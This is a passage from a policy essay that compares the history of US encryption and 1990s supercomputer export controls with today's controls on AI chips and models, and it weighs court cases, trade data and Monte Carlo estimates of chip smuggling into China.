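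American companies had written those weak modes into their software to satisfy the export rules, and for 15 years hardly anyone had removed them. FREAK affected connections between Apple or Android devices and hundreds of thousands of websites, possibly millions. The size of the damage is unknown, because Kehl and colleagues, who were writing to warn against new government access to encryption, describe what an attacker could do, not thefts traced to the flaws. The flaws also exposed Americans, long after the policy had stopped helping the NSA.

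Even the repeal was incomplete. The January 2000 rule still required a technical review before the first sale of most products, reports after many sales, and a licence to sell anything outside the retail category to a foreign government. Equipment for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail. Diffie and Landau elsewhere call the change a "virtually complete capitulation", but they describe these terms as a clever compromise because national communications systems are the NSA's main target. The October 2000 rule, also titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* and issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, lifted the waiting period and the special treatment of government buyers for the EU and eight other countries, but kept both for other countries. A year after the general release, the government still defended the review, reporting and licence requirements in the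 Bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

The review itself was useful to the government. Companies had to send a copy of each application to an office at the NSA's address in Fort Meade, Maryland. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, told Jarvis and Martin that if foreigners were going to buy encryption, it was better for them to buy an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one "that we didn't know anything about". A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor anyone else in Congress took up the idea, and he soon dropped it.

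## Comparing the goods: software, 1990s computers and AI chips

The history of encryption can predict the fate of the chip controls only if chips are hard to control for the same reasons that encryption was. Chips and encryption software have almost nothing in common physically. High-performance computers are a closer match, and they give critics of the chip controls a better case than encryption does. The United States restricted their export for decades, then repeatedly raised the limits from the mid-1990s as ordinary computers caught up.

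### Copying a program and building a cluster

The source code of PGP filled one printed book. If the book had 1,000 pages of 5,000 characters each, which is probably an overestimate, the code came to about five megabytes and would have fitted on four floppy disks. Copying the disks took minutes, cost almost nothing and left the original in place.

Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore needs 12,500 servers and about 128 megawatts, or 1.1 terawatt-hours over a full year, before counting networking, storage and cooling. At four servers to a rack and 2.5 square metres per rack, including its share of the aisles, the racks alone would cover about 7,800 square metres, or one and a half American football fields. Woodward and Rogoyski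 put the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI processors at $3 billion to $5 billion. Anyone who wants a second cluster has to buy the same hardware, power and space again, and keep replacing the parts that fail.

The difference matters most when some goods get past the controls. Once one copy of PGP got abroad, everyone there could have it, so stopping 99 copies out of 100 would not have kept it from them. The encryption controls could partly work only by keeping strong encryption out of mass-market products. A smuggled chip, however, gives the buyer only that chip's computing power. If officials stop half the chips that Chinese developers try to buy, the developers end up with about half the computing power they wanted, and they have probably paid more for it.

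This doesn't make chips hard to smuggle. Nobody has to move a whole cluster at once, and a single server fits in a van.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They contrast compute with encryption, citing the US government's failure to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s as an example of how hard algorithms are to govern. This table gives some of their ratings.

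| Property | Compute | Algorithms | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, not measurements. They also describe compute in general, and a government controlling exports is in a weaker position than one regulating data centres in its own country.

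Large clusters are easy to notice. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had more than 100 megawatts of power capacity in 2023. But most large data centres contain ordinary computers, and an owner could put AI chips underground or inside another industrial site. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Software that classifies a data centre's work has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operators weren't trying to hide it. By the time a satellite spots a new data centre in China, the chips are already there, so detection can show Washington that chips have got past a control, and perhaps help it find the supplier, but can't recover them.

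A good is excludable if its holder can stop other people from using it. Chips are excludable because the holder can unplug them, and compute is also rival because two people can't use the same processing power at the same moment. But after a sale the holder is the buyer, and BIS can't turn the chip off. Ansari observes that the chip controls depend on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, catch diversion through third countries, and stop forbidden buyers from renting chips or combining weaker ones. The controls don't provide any of these abilities. Engineers could build meters or locks into the chips, but Ansari reports an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes renting through the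 cloud as "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

Chips are also easy to count, and their speed is easy to measure. Deciding which ones to control is harder, because the graphics processors in gaming computers do similar arithmetic. CNAS (2024) called the problem of separating data-centre chips from consumer ones "to some extent intractable".

The concentrated supply chain is the best reason to expect chips to differ from encryption. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and later, and Samsung had the rest, according to Sastry and colleagues. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. By contrast, hundreds of foreign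 encryption products existed by 1999, and a competent programmer could write another.

However, one of the companies at these chokepoints is in Taiwan and another is in the Netherlands, so the US government needs help from other governments. The concentration also may not last, because Chinese firms are working on substitutes. Ansari argues that the time governments have to use the concentration to build controls into the hardware is already shrinking.

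### The limits on high-performance computers

Supercomputers once had much the same advantages. They were large and expensive, few companies made them, and officials could rate their speed with a single figure. This figure, called "composite theoretical performance", was expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It described a machine's theoretical capability rather than how fast it would run a particular program.

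GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes the computer export rules that took effect in January 1996. They raised the limit for most licence-free exports from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS. Above that, the rules depended on the destination. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer without a licence. Civilian buyers in Russia and China could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers there up to 2,000. Exports to states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism remained essentially prohibited.

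In December 2003 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised the general limit from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The new limit was 95 times that of January 1996, so it had doubled about every 14 months. The Department of Commerce acknowledged in a report on its controls that computers were spreading and improving so quickly that there was "a decreasing probability" of the controls achieving their purpose.

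Faster processors did much to undermine the limits on computer exports. A limit that had applied only to supercomputers soon applied to business machines, which companies sold in large numbers through resellers. Buyers could also turn machines below the limit into a computer above it. Some machines had empty slots for more processors, so a customer could add processor boards later without the maker's help or knowledge. Or the customer could connect many personal computers or workstations, each far below the limit, and divide a problem among them. Such a cluster moves data between its parts more slowly than a supercomputer does, so it works best on problems whose parts can be solved mostly independently. Still, the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counted clusters of easily available machines as high-performance computers. Government agencies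 told GAO they had no evidence that any country of concern had secretly upgraded American machines in breach of the rules.

The measure also stopped identifying the machines that worried officials. The government replaced it in 2006 because, as the notice in the Federal Register (2006) explains, its formula treated systems built from cheap, widely available microprocessors as equivalent to specially built supercomputers.

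### When a computer becomes uncontrollable

The government based its 1996 limits largely on a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that controls on computers make sense only if important national security problems require those computers, countries of concern are able to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible.

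They turned this into a test for any proposed limit *T*:

L ≤ T ≤ U

Here *L* is the performance below which control is no longer practical, and *U* is the performance that the important military uses require. A limit below *L* burdens exporters without stopping anyone from getting the computers, and a limit above *U* allows the export of computers powerful enough for those military uses. If *L* rises above *U*, no sensible limit exists.

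In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put *L* at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of military research and design uses required about 7,000 MTOPS or more. A group of operational uses, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, required about 10,000 or more. On these figures, the government would lose the chance to protect the least demanding uses in the first group by about 1997 and those in the second by 2000. Goodman and colleagues conjectured that most national security uses were already possible on uncontrollable computers or soon would be. They recommended reviewing the limits at least once a year.

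Their estimate of *L* drew on what countries of concern could build themselves and on how hard it was to keep track of Western machines. GAO lists six things they considered in judging how hard a computer was to track: its power, how easily users could upgrade it, its size, the number sold, whether the maker sold it directly or through resellers, and the price of the entry-level version. Goodman and colleagues thought a model became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, when the first owners started replacing their machines and the maker lost track of where they went.

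GAO found no empirical evidence in the study for the claim that these computers were uncontrollable, and no estimate of what controlling them would cost. The study suggested that tracking became difficult between 200 units and several thousand, a very wide range. The study also didn't assess what countries of concern could do with the computers, although the government had asked for this. The lead author told GAO that the data didn't exist. In a later report, also called *Export Controls*, GAO said it couldn't assess the July 1999 limits either, because officials had never clearly defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

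GAO studied foreign availability and found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market. Three Japanese firms competed with them worldwide, and one German and one British firm did so mainly in Europe, but all three countries had controls similar to the American ones. Russia, China and India had built their own machines, which GAO believed were limited. It concluded that countries such as China could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. So if the controls were failing in 1998, it was because American products had become too common to track, not because foreign companies had replaced American ones.

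Relaxing the limits had drawbacks. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters had to judge for themselves whether a Russian or Chinese customer was civilian or military. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. A US House select committee later judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work and that workstations from the United States had greatly increased China's computing power.

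### Whether the computer precedent fits AI chips

Controlling AI chips looks close to hopeless by the Stanford criteria. Developers buy the chips to link them together, and Nvidia has sold millions, whereas the study predicted that control would become difficult at several thousand units.

But a weapons laboratory in the 1990s needed a fixed amount of computing power for a given calculation. A few smuggled machines could be enough, and once ordinary machines could do the job, the control had lost its purpose. Frontier AI companies keep wanting more computing power. According to Ansari, the compute used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles only every 1.43 years. If both trends held for three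 years, training compute would grow 64-fold and chip speed about fourfold, so a developer would need some 15 times as many chips or have to run them for longer. Woodward and Rogoyski note that growth may now be slowing. Even so, *U* has been rising along with *L*, which it mostly didn't do in the Stanford study.

Whether the precedent fits therefore depends on what Washington wants to prevent. If it wants to keep China from ever having some fixed ability, such as a model that can find a certain kind of software flaw, the controls will weaken over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and faster chips add to the effect. If it wants China's best models to stay behind America's, faster chips don't undermine the controls in the same way, because they help American developers too.

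BIS has also learned from clustering. The MTOPS limit applied to each computer separately, so buyers could get around it by connecting several. The November 2026 rule on data centres adds up the TPP of all the chips, so buyers can't get around it by splitting a cluster into smaller machines in the same data centre, though they might by splitting it among several data centres.

### Chips designed to fit under the limits

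Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips for China to fall just under the export limits in force at the time. The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and at least 600 gigabytes a second of bandwidth for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia chose to stay below the bandwidth threshold, so it could sell its chips to China without a licence.

| Chip | American original | What Nvidia reduced | What the government did |
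|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Speed of data exchange with other chips | Controlled it in the 2023 revision |
| H800 | H100 | Speed of data exchange; 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific computing uses more than AI does | Controlled it in the 2023 revision |
| H20 | H100 | Total arithmetic, to about 15 per cent of the original | Required a licence in April 2025; approved sales that August |

The rule was meant to keep China years behind, but it only somewhat slowed communication between the chips China could still buy. Those chips, the A800 and H800, had essentially the same processors as the banned ones. Slower connections are a nuisance in a large cluster, but programmers can partly work around them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its H800s.

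The revised rules removed the bandwidth condition and added "performance density", a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. This stopped companies from avoiding the TPP limit by selling several small, efficient chips in place of one big one. As Del Sozzo and colleagues set out the limits in force in January 2025, a chip came under the controls if any of these was true:

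- its TPP was 4,800 or more;
- its TPP was 2,400 or more and its density was at least 1.6;
- its TPP was 1,600 or more and its density was at least 3.2.

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 2.9. It falls just short of the second line on TPP and the third on density.

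This resembles the 1990s, except that each version of the chip rule made Nvidia remove more of what the government cared about, whereas the computer limits were only ever raised. The A800 lost none of its 16-bit arithmetic performance, while the H20 had about 85 per cent less than the H100. The chip limits still did not cover memory, the H20's main strength, until BIS set a limit on memory bandwidth in January 2026.

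A fixed limit on AI chips also becomes stricter as the best chips improve, at least until consumer products reach it. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the most powerful Nvidia chip available in the United States, the B300, with the most powerful one that could be exported under the rules of January 2025. The B300 had 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP). The December 2025 decision to allow sales of the H200 cut this to 3.54 times. Per dollar spent, the gap fell from 5.16 times to 2.57 times. These figures compare single chips and don't account for smuggling or renting better ones. The biggest loosening so far came from a presidential decision, not from a discovery that H200s had become impossible to control.

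The Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, warns that fixed limits can quickly become outdated, and describes a sliding scale as one option. The Stanford study's annual reviews would have served the same purpose. A scale tied to the best American chip could preserve a chosen gap between that chip and those sold to China, but it would also let China buy better chips every year.

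### What COCOM achieved

The United States and its allies also restricted computer exports through COCOM, which operated from 1949 to 1994 as an informal agreement without a treaty. Goodman and colleagues called the computer controls of that period "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and said there were few cases of countries covertly obtaining Western high-performance computers.

In the ChinaTalk newsletter article *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry also write that COCOM worked "for all intents and purposes". Sastry is the lead author of the paper on the four properties of compute. But much of their article is about how badly the members enforced the rules. Of 17 members, only the United States controlled what buyers did with its goods after the first sale. Soviet agents obtained mainframes, industrial computers and supercomputers, often through third countries,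 and the Western response was usually weak.

Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, are more pessimistic. They argue that COCOM's lists kept growing, that the Soviet Union got key technologies anyway, and that enforcement caused bitter disputes among allies. In the best-known case, Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Galeev and Sastry add that the suppliers were still adjusting the software at Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984.

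Lind and Mastanduno cite evidence that COCOM had some effect. Philip Hanson concluded in a study that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years, though he ran the Defense Department's export control effort and had an interest in judging it favorably. Soon afterwards the CIA revealed that poor enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

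Although the two accounts reach different verdicts, both say that the Soviet Union made poor use of the technology it obtained. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer, and ministries outbidding one another. Lind and Mastanduno think Soviet economic inefficiency was perhaps the main reason for the technology gap. If they are right, the Soviet system itself caused some of the damage attributed to COCOM, and similar controls should achieve less against China, whose companies are far better at turning technology into products. However, Galeev and Sastry see some similar waste in Chinese stockpiles of underused chips.

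Smuggling may nonetheless be less useful to China than it was to the Soviet Union. A few milling machines could make propellers for a whole fleet, but an AI developer that wants to keep up needs tens of thousands of chips, and more when the next generation arrives. That favours the controls, but only if the allies cooperate. According to both accounts, cooperation will probably be harder to get now, because China trades with those allies far more than the Soviet Union ever did.

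### Models as files and as services

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models. It ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

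The government appears to have acted because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the jailbreak demonstration had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the government's concerns. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

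Woodward and Rogoyski discuss the order alongside the crypto wars, and the comparison fits open-weight models well. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, an export control has about as little chance of recalling them as it had of recalling PGP. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

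Customers used Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by sending requests to computers that held the weights, and nobody outside had a copy. A supplier can withdraw a hosted model more easily than a chip because it keeps control of the model after the sale. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing access. No encryption company could have withdrawn a program that its customers had already installed. The supplier would lose this control if someone stole the weights, however, and Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals or foreign governments might do so.

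The order hurt Americans, as the encryption controls did by weakening the software sold to them. Americans lost access to two models because the supplier couldn't exclude foreigners quickly enough. This may be easier to avoid next time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note on the order, advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

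Foreign substitutes matter for hosted models as they did for encryption, but so far they are only partial. Woodward and Rogoyski report British and American government tests of Kimi K3, published three weeks after the restrictions ended. On a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of those models. A foreign user whom Washington cut off in July could have found a useful but weaker replacement.

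Even a published model takes far more hardware to use than PGP, which ran on an ordinary personal computer. At four bits per number, Kimi K3 would need at least 18 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold its weights, and many more to serve a large number of users. Export controls can't stop people from copying a published model, but controls on chips can still limit how many copies they run.

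## Court cases, trade records and estimates of chip smuggling

Nobody knows how many controlled AI chips smugglers have moved into China. The two best-known estimates have medians of about 140,000 chips for 2024 and 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. In each estimate, the top of the range is at least five times the bottom. Both are based on a small number of prosecutions and news investigations, and courts have tested very few of the allegations.

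### Prosecutions

The largest case became public on 19 March 2026, when prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes them as a co-founder of an American server maker, a general manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Agents arrested the co-founder, Wally Liaw, and the broker, but the manager remained a fugitive. The server maker is Super Micro, which said prosecutors had not named it or its chief executive in the indictment (Fortune, 2026).

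Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The company claimed to be the final user, then sent many of the servers on to China in unmarked boxes. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers to deceive Super Micro's own auditors, and used some again when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Surveillance cameras recorded the broker and another man preparing the dummies.

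The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the company bought, which may be more than what reached China. Prosecutors quantify the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went there. They allege that most of the rest went to China too, because the company had nowhere to store or use so many. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, gives a reason to believe them. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm, and the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred.

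The other known cases are much smaller. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI, lists the number of chips in each. Only one of its figures, the 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case, comes from a plea deal. Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 over $390 million worth of servers. One defendant, the chief executive of the cloud company Aperia, has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI attributes about 10,000 H100s to Aperia and 5,600 to Li Ming, which together make up the same $390 million. It also counts allegations against ALX Solutions (about 1,600 H100s) and in what it calls the Janford Realtor case (400 A100s, an older chip).

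When Epoch AI made its count in April 2026, the plea deal accounted for fewer than 2,000 chips and the contested or untested cases for nearly 100,000, about 80,000 of them from the Super Micro case. If the jury acquits, or finds that half the servers never left Southeast Asia, the documented total will fall substantially. Prosecutions also lag behind events. BIS had stopped Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the case became public, and similar investigations may be under way now.

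### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, is the best-known smuggling suspect, though it has faced no public charges. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2026) recounts the company's origins, drawing on *New York Times* reporting. In October 2023, Washington extended the chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly incorporated Singapore company, and four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider.

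Megaspeed had no customers at the time, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Then the Chinese technology company Alibaba signed up as its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars to buy chips. Suppliers could ship them without a licence because on paper the buyer was Singaporean. Renting them to Alibaba was also generally lawful until the November 2026 rule. So Megaspeed could have had a profitable and legal business serving China without smuggling chips.

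Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

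Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one". As Grunewald points out, Nvidia hasn't said how many it found in those warehouses. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling chips.

If Nvidia's second count is right, there may be no missing chips. But the Super Micro indictment makes a warehouse count weaker evidence, because the defendants allegedly used replicas to get through an audit. Nvidia also had reasons to want a reassuring answer. It had supplied the chips, and in November 2026 it began investigating Huang over a personal relationship with a senior Megaspeed executive. When Singapore detained that executive, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed to ask what was happening. An independent count with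 serial numbers would be stronger evidence than another statement from Nvidia.

On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS will presume that their licence applications should be denied. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips but did not say that a diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. Officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026), and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The listing came after Megaspeed had received its $4.6 billion worth of hardware.

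More direct evidence of smuggling appeared within a week. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, said that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia Blackwell chips, which US rules keep out of China, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) then reported the Taiwanese manufacturer's statement that the server had originally gone to Malaysia. The server's presence in Shanghai proves that somebody moved it there, but not that Megaspeed did or that the 50,000 chips went the same way.

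Huang testified to both houses of Congress in the first week of December. He had long insisted that there was no evidence of smuggling, but he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he probably became aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China. Senators asked repeatedly how many chips Megaspeed had received, but Huang gave no figure. According to McGuire, Huang said he hadn't known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. McGuire treats the diversion as established, although nobody has proved it.

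Huang also argued that he could not answer for companies that bought Nvidia's chips from its customers. This argument is self-serving, but resale is a real problem. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other suppliers. McGuire thinks one of those suppliers may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The controls don't prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States, so Nvidia's customers could sell to Aivres without a licence.

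The technology news site The Information reported a much larger allegation, that Megaspeed's founder helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. It cited two anonymous people who know her. Nobody has established how many of these chips were also among Megaspeed's own purchases. Two such sources are weak evidence for a number larger than the total for all the cases in Epoch AI's list.

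### Customs records and seizures

When goods cross a border, the customs services on both sides usually record them, and economists compare the two records to look for smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, makes this comparison for computer servers. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion of server exports to China that Malaysia recorded.

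Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Selling the controlled chips is not illegal in China, so an importer there has little reason to disguise them, but an exporter in Malaysia has good reason to mislabel them. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers with AI chips that were declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). If the servers had gone to China, Malaysian customs might have recorded an export of parts and Chinese customs an import of servers.

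The records can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling. China may attribute a Malaysian-made server to Malaysia even if it arrived through Hong Kong, while Malaysia may record the same server as an export to Hong Kong. The two countries may use different product codes or prices, and many servers contain no AI chips. The gap could therefore overstate chip smuggling. But it leaves out chips that travelled through other countries and servers that both sides recorded under a false description. Juniewicz calls the data "consistent with" smuggling, and they support little more than that.

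Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. At the same prices, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond very roughly to 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is well below Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling. The gap may include some of the same servers as the court cases, so adding the two could count those servers twice.

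Grunewald and Fist use a weaker trade figure, the 18 per cent of Nvidia's 2024 revenue that came from Singapore. They doubt that Singapore and its neighbours needed so many chips. But a company can bill a customer in Singapore for goods it ships elsewhere, so revenue by country is a poor guide to where chips are.

C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions instead. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also searched Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, usually as part of much larger contracts.

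These numbers are tiny compared with the $3.2 billion gap, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the total, since it counted only chips that the documents named. The documents are more useful for identifying the buyers, most of which have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. A laboratory that needs a few dozen chips can evidently get them. If the aim was to deny the Chinese military any use of American AI chips, the controls have failed, just as the encryption controls failed to keep PGP from a careful terrorist.

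### How Grunewald and Fist reached 140,000 chips

The estimate for 2024 comes from Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for CNAS. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range the researchers consider plausible, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the spread shows how uncertain the estimate is.

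Most of their total comes from a simple multiplication:

chips smuggled in a year = number of sellers in China × chips sold per seller

Grunewald and Fist based their estimate of the number of sellers on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of July 2024, which found about 70 distributors advertising controlled chips online. The reporters made direct contact with 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed the true number could be half or double, and used a range of 38 to 150. They assumed each seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

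On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller a year. Multiplying them gives about 118,000 chips, which is close to the published median.

They then allowed for larger operations, in which a cloud company in South or Southeast Asia orders chips for its own data centres and sends some of them on to China. They assumed that one to ten such companies each ordered 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverted 40 to 99 per cent of them. The simulation included these companies alongside the ordinary sellers in only 20 per cent of cases. In 75 per cent it included the sellers alone, and in the remaining 5 per cent they assumed that the whole approach was wrong and drew from a wide spread of other outcomes. The median was around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

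The weakest input is sales per seller. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected give an average of about 200 chips a year, the bottom of the range they used. At that rate, 70 sellers would have moved 14,000 chips, a tenth of the median estimate. They had some reason to go higher, because the same reports described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. But reporters are more likely to hear about big orders, and nobody knows how many of the 70 sellers ever handled one.

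They checked the result against online listings, finding 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards on three Chinese websites. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying these averages to all the listings gives a total of roughly 98,000 chips. That is close to the simulation's result, perhaps closer than we should expect from such poor data. Stock figures came from only one of the three sites, some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

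Grunewald and Fist say that their method probably understates how hard smuggling is, since they concentrated on ways it could succeed. Later cases suggest that they instead underestimated smuggling. They gave the cloud-company route only a one-in-five chance of mattering in 2024, but the two largest sets of allegations since then, about Super Micro's customer and Megaspeed, both involve big orders by companies that claimed to be the final user. In October 2023, before the wave of press reports, they had put the median for 2024 at 12,500 chips if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their estimate rose elevenfold in under two years, which suggests that it depends heavily on what journalists happen to uncover.

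### How Epoch AI reached 660,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling in two ways and combined the results. One method starts with chips leaving lawful supply chains, and the other with chips on sale in China. A smuggled chip normally passes through both stages, so the two methods should give about the same answer.

For chips leaving the supply chain, Epoch AI added up the public allegations. The cases in its list come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Super Micro and Megaspeed make up 89 per cent of the second figure. Then it adjusted the total for false or exaggerated allegations and for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

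smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share detected

It assumed that reports were about 80 per cent accurate overall and applied further discounts to particular cases. It used a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion in servers for Super Micro, and a range starting at zero for Megaspeed. It used a median of about 25 per cent for the share of smuggling detected, with a range given as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

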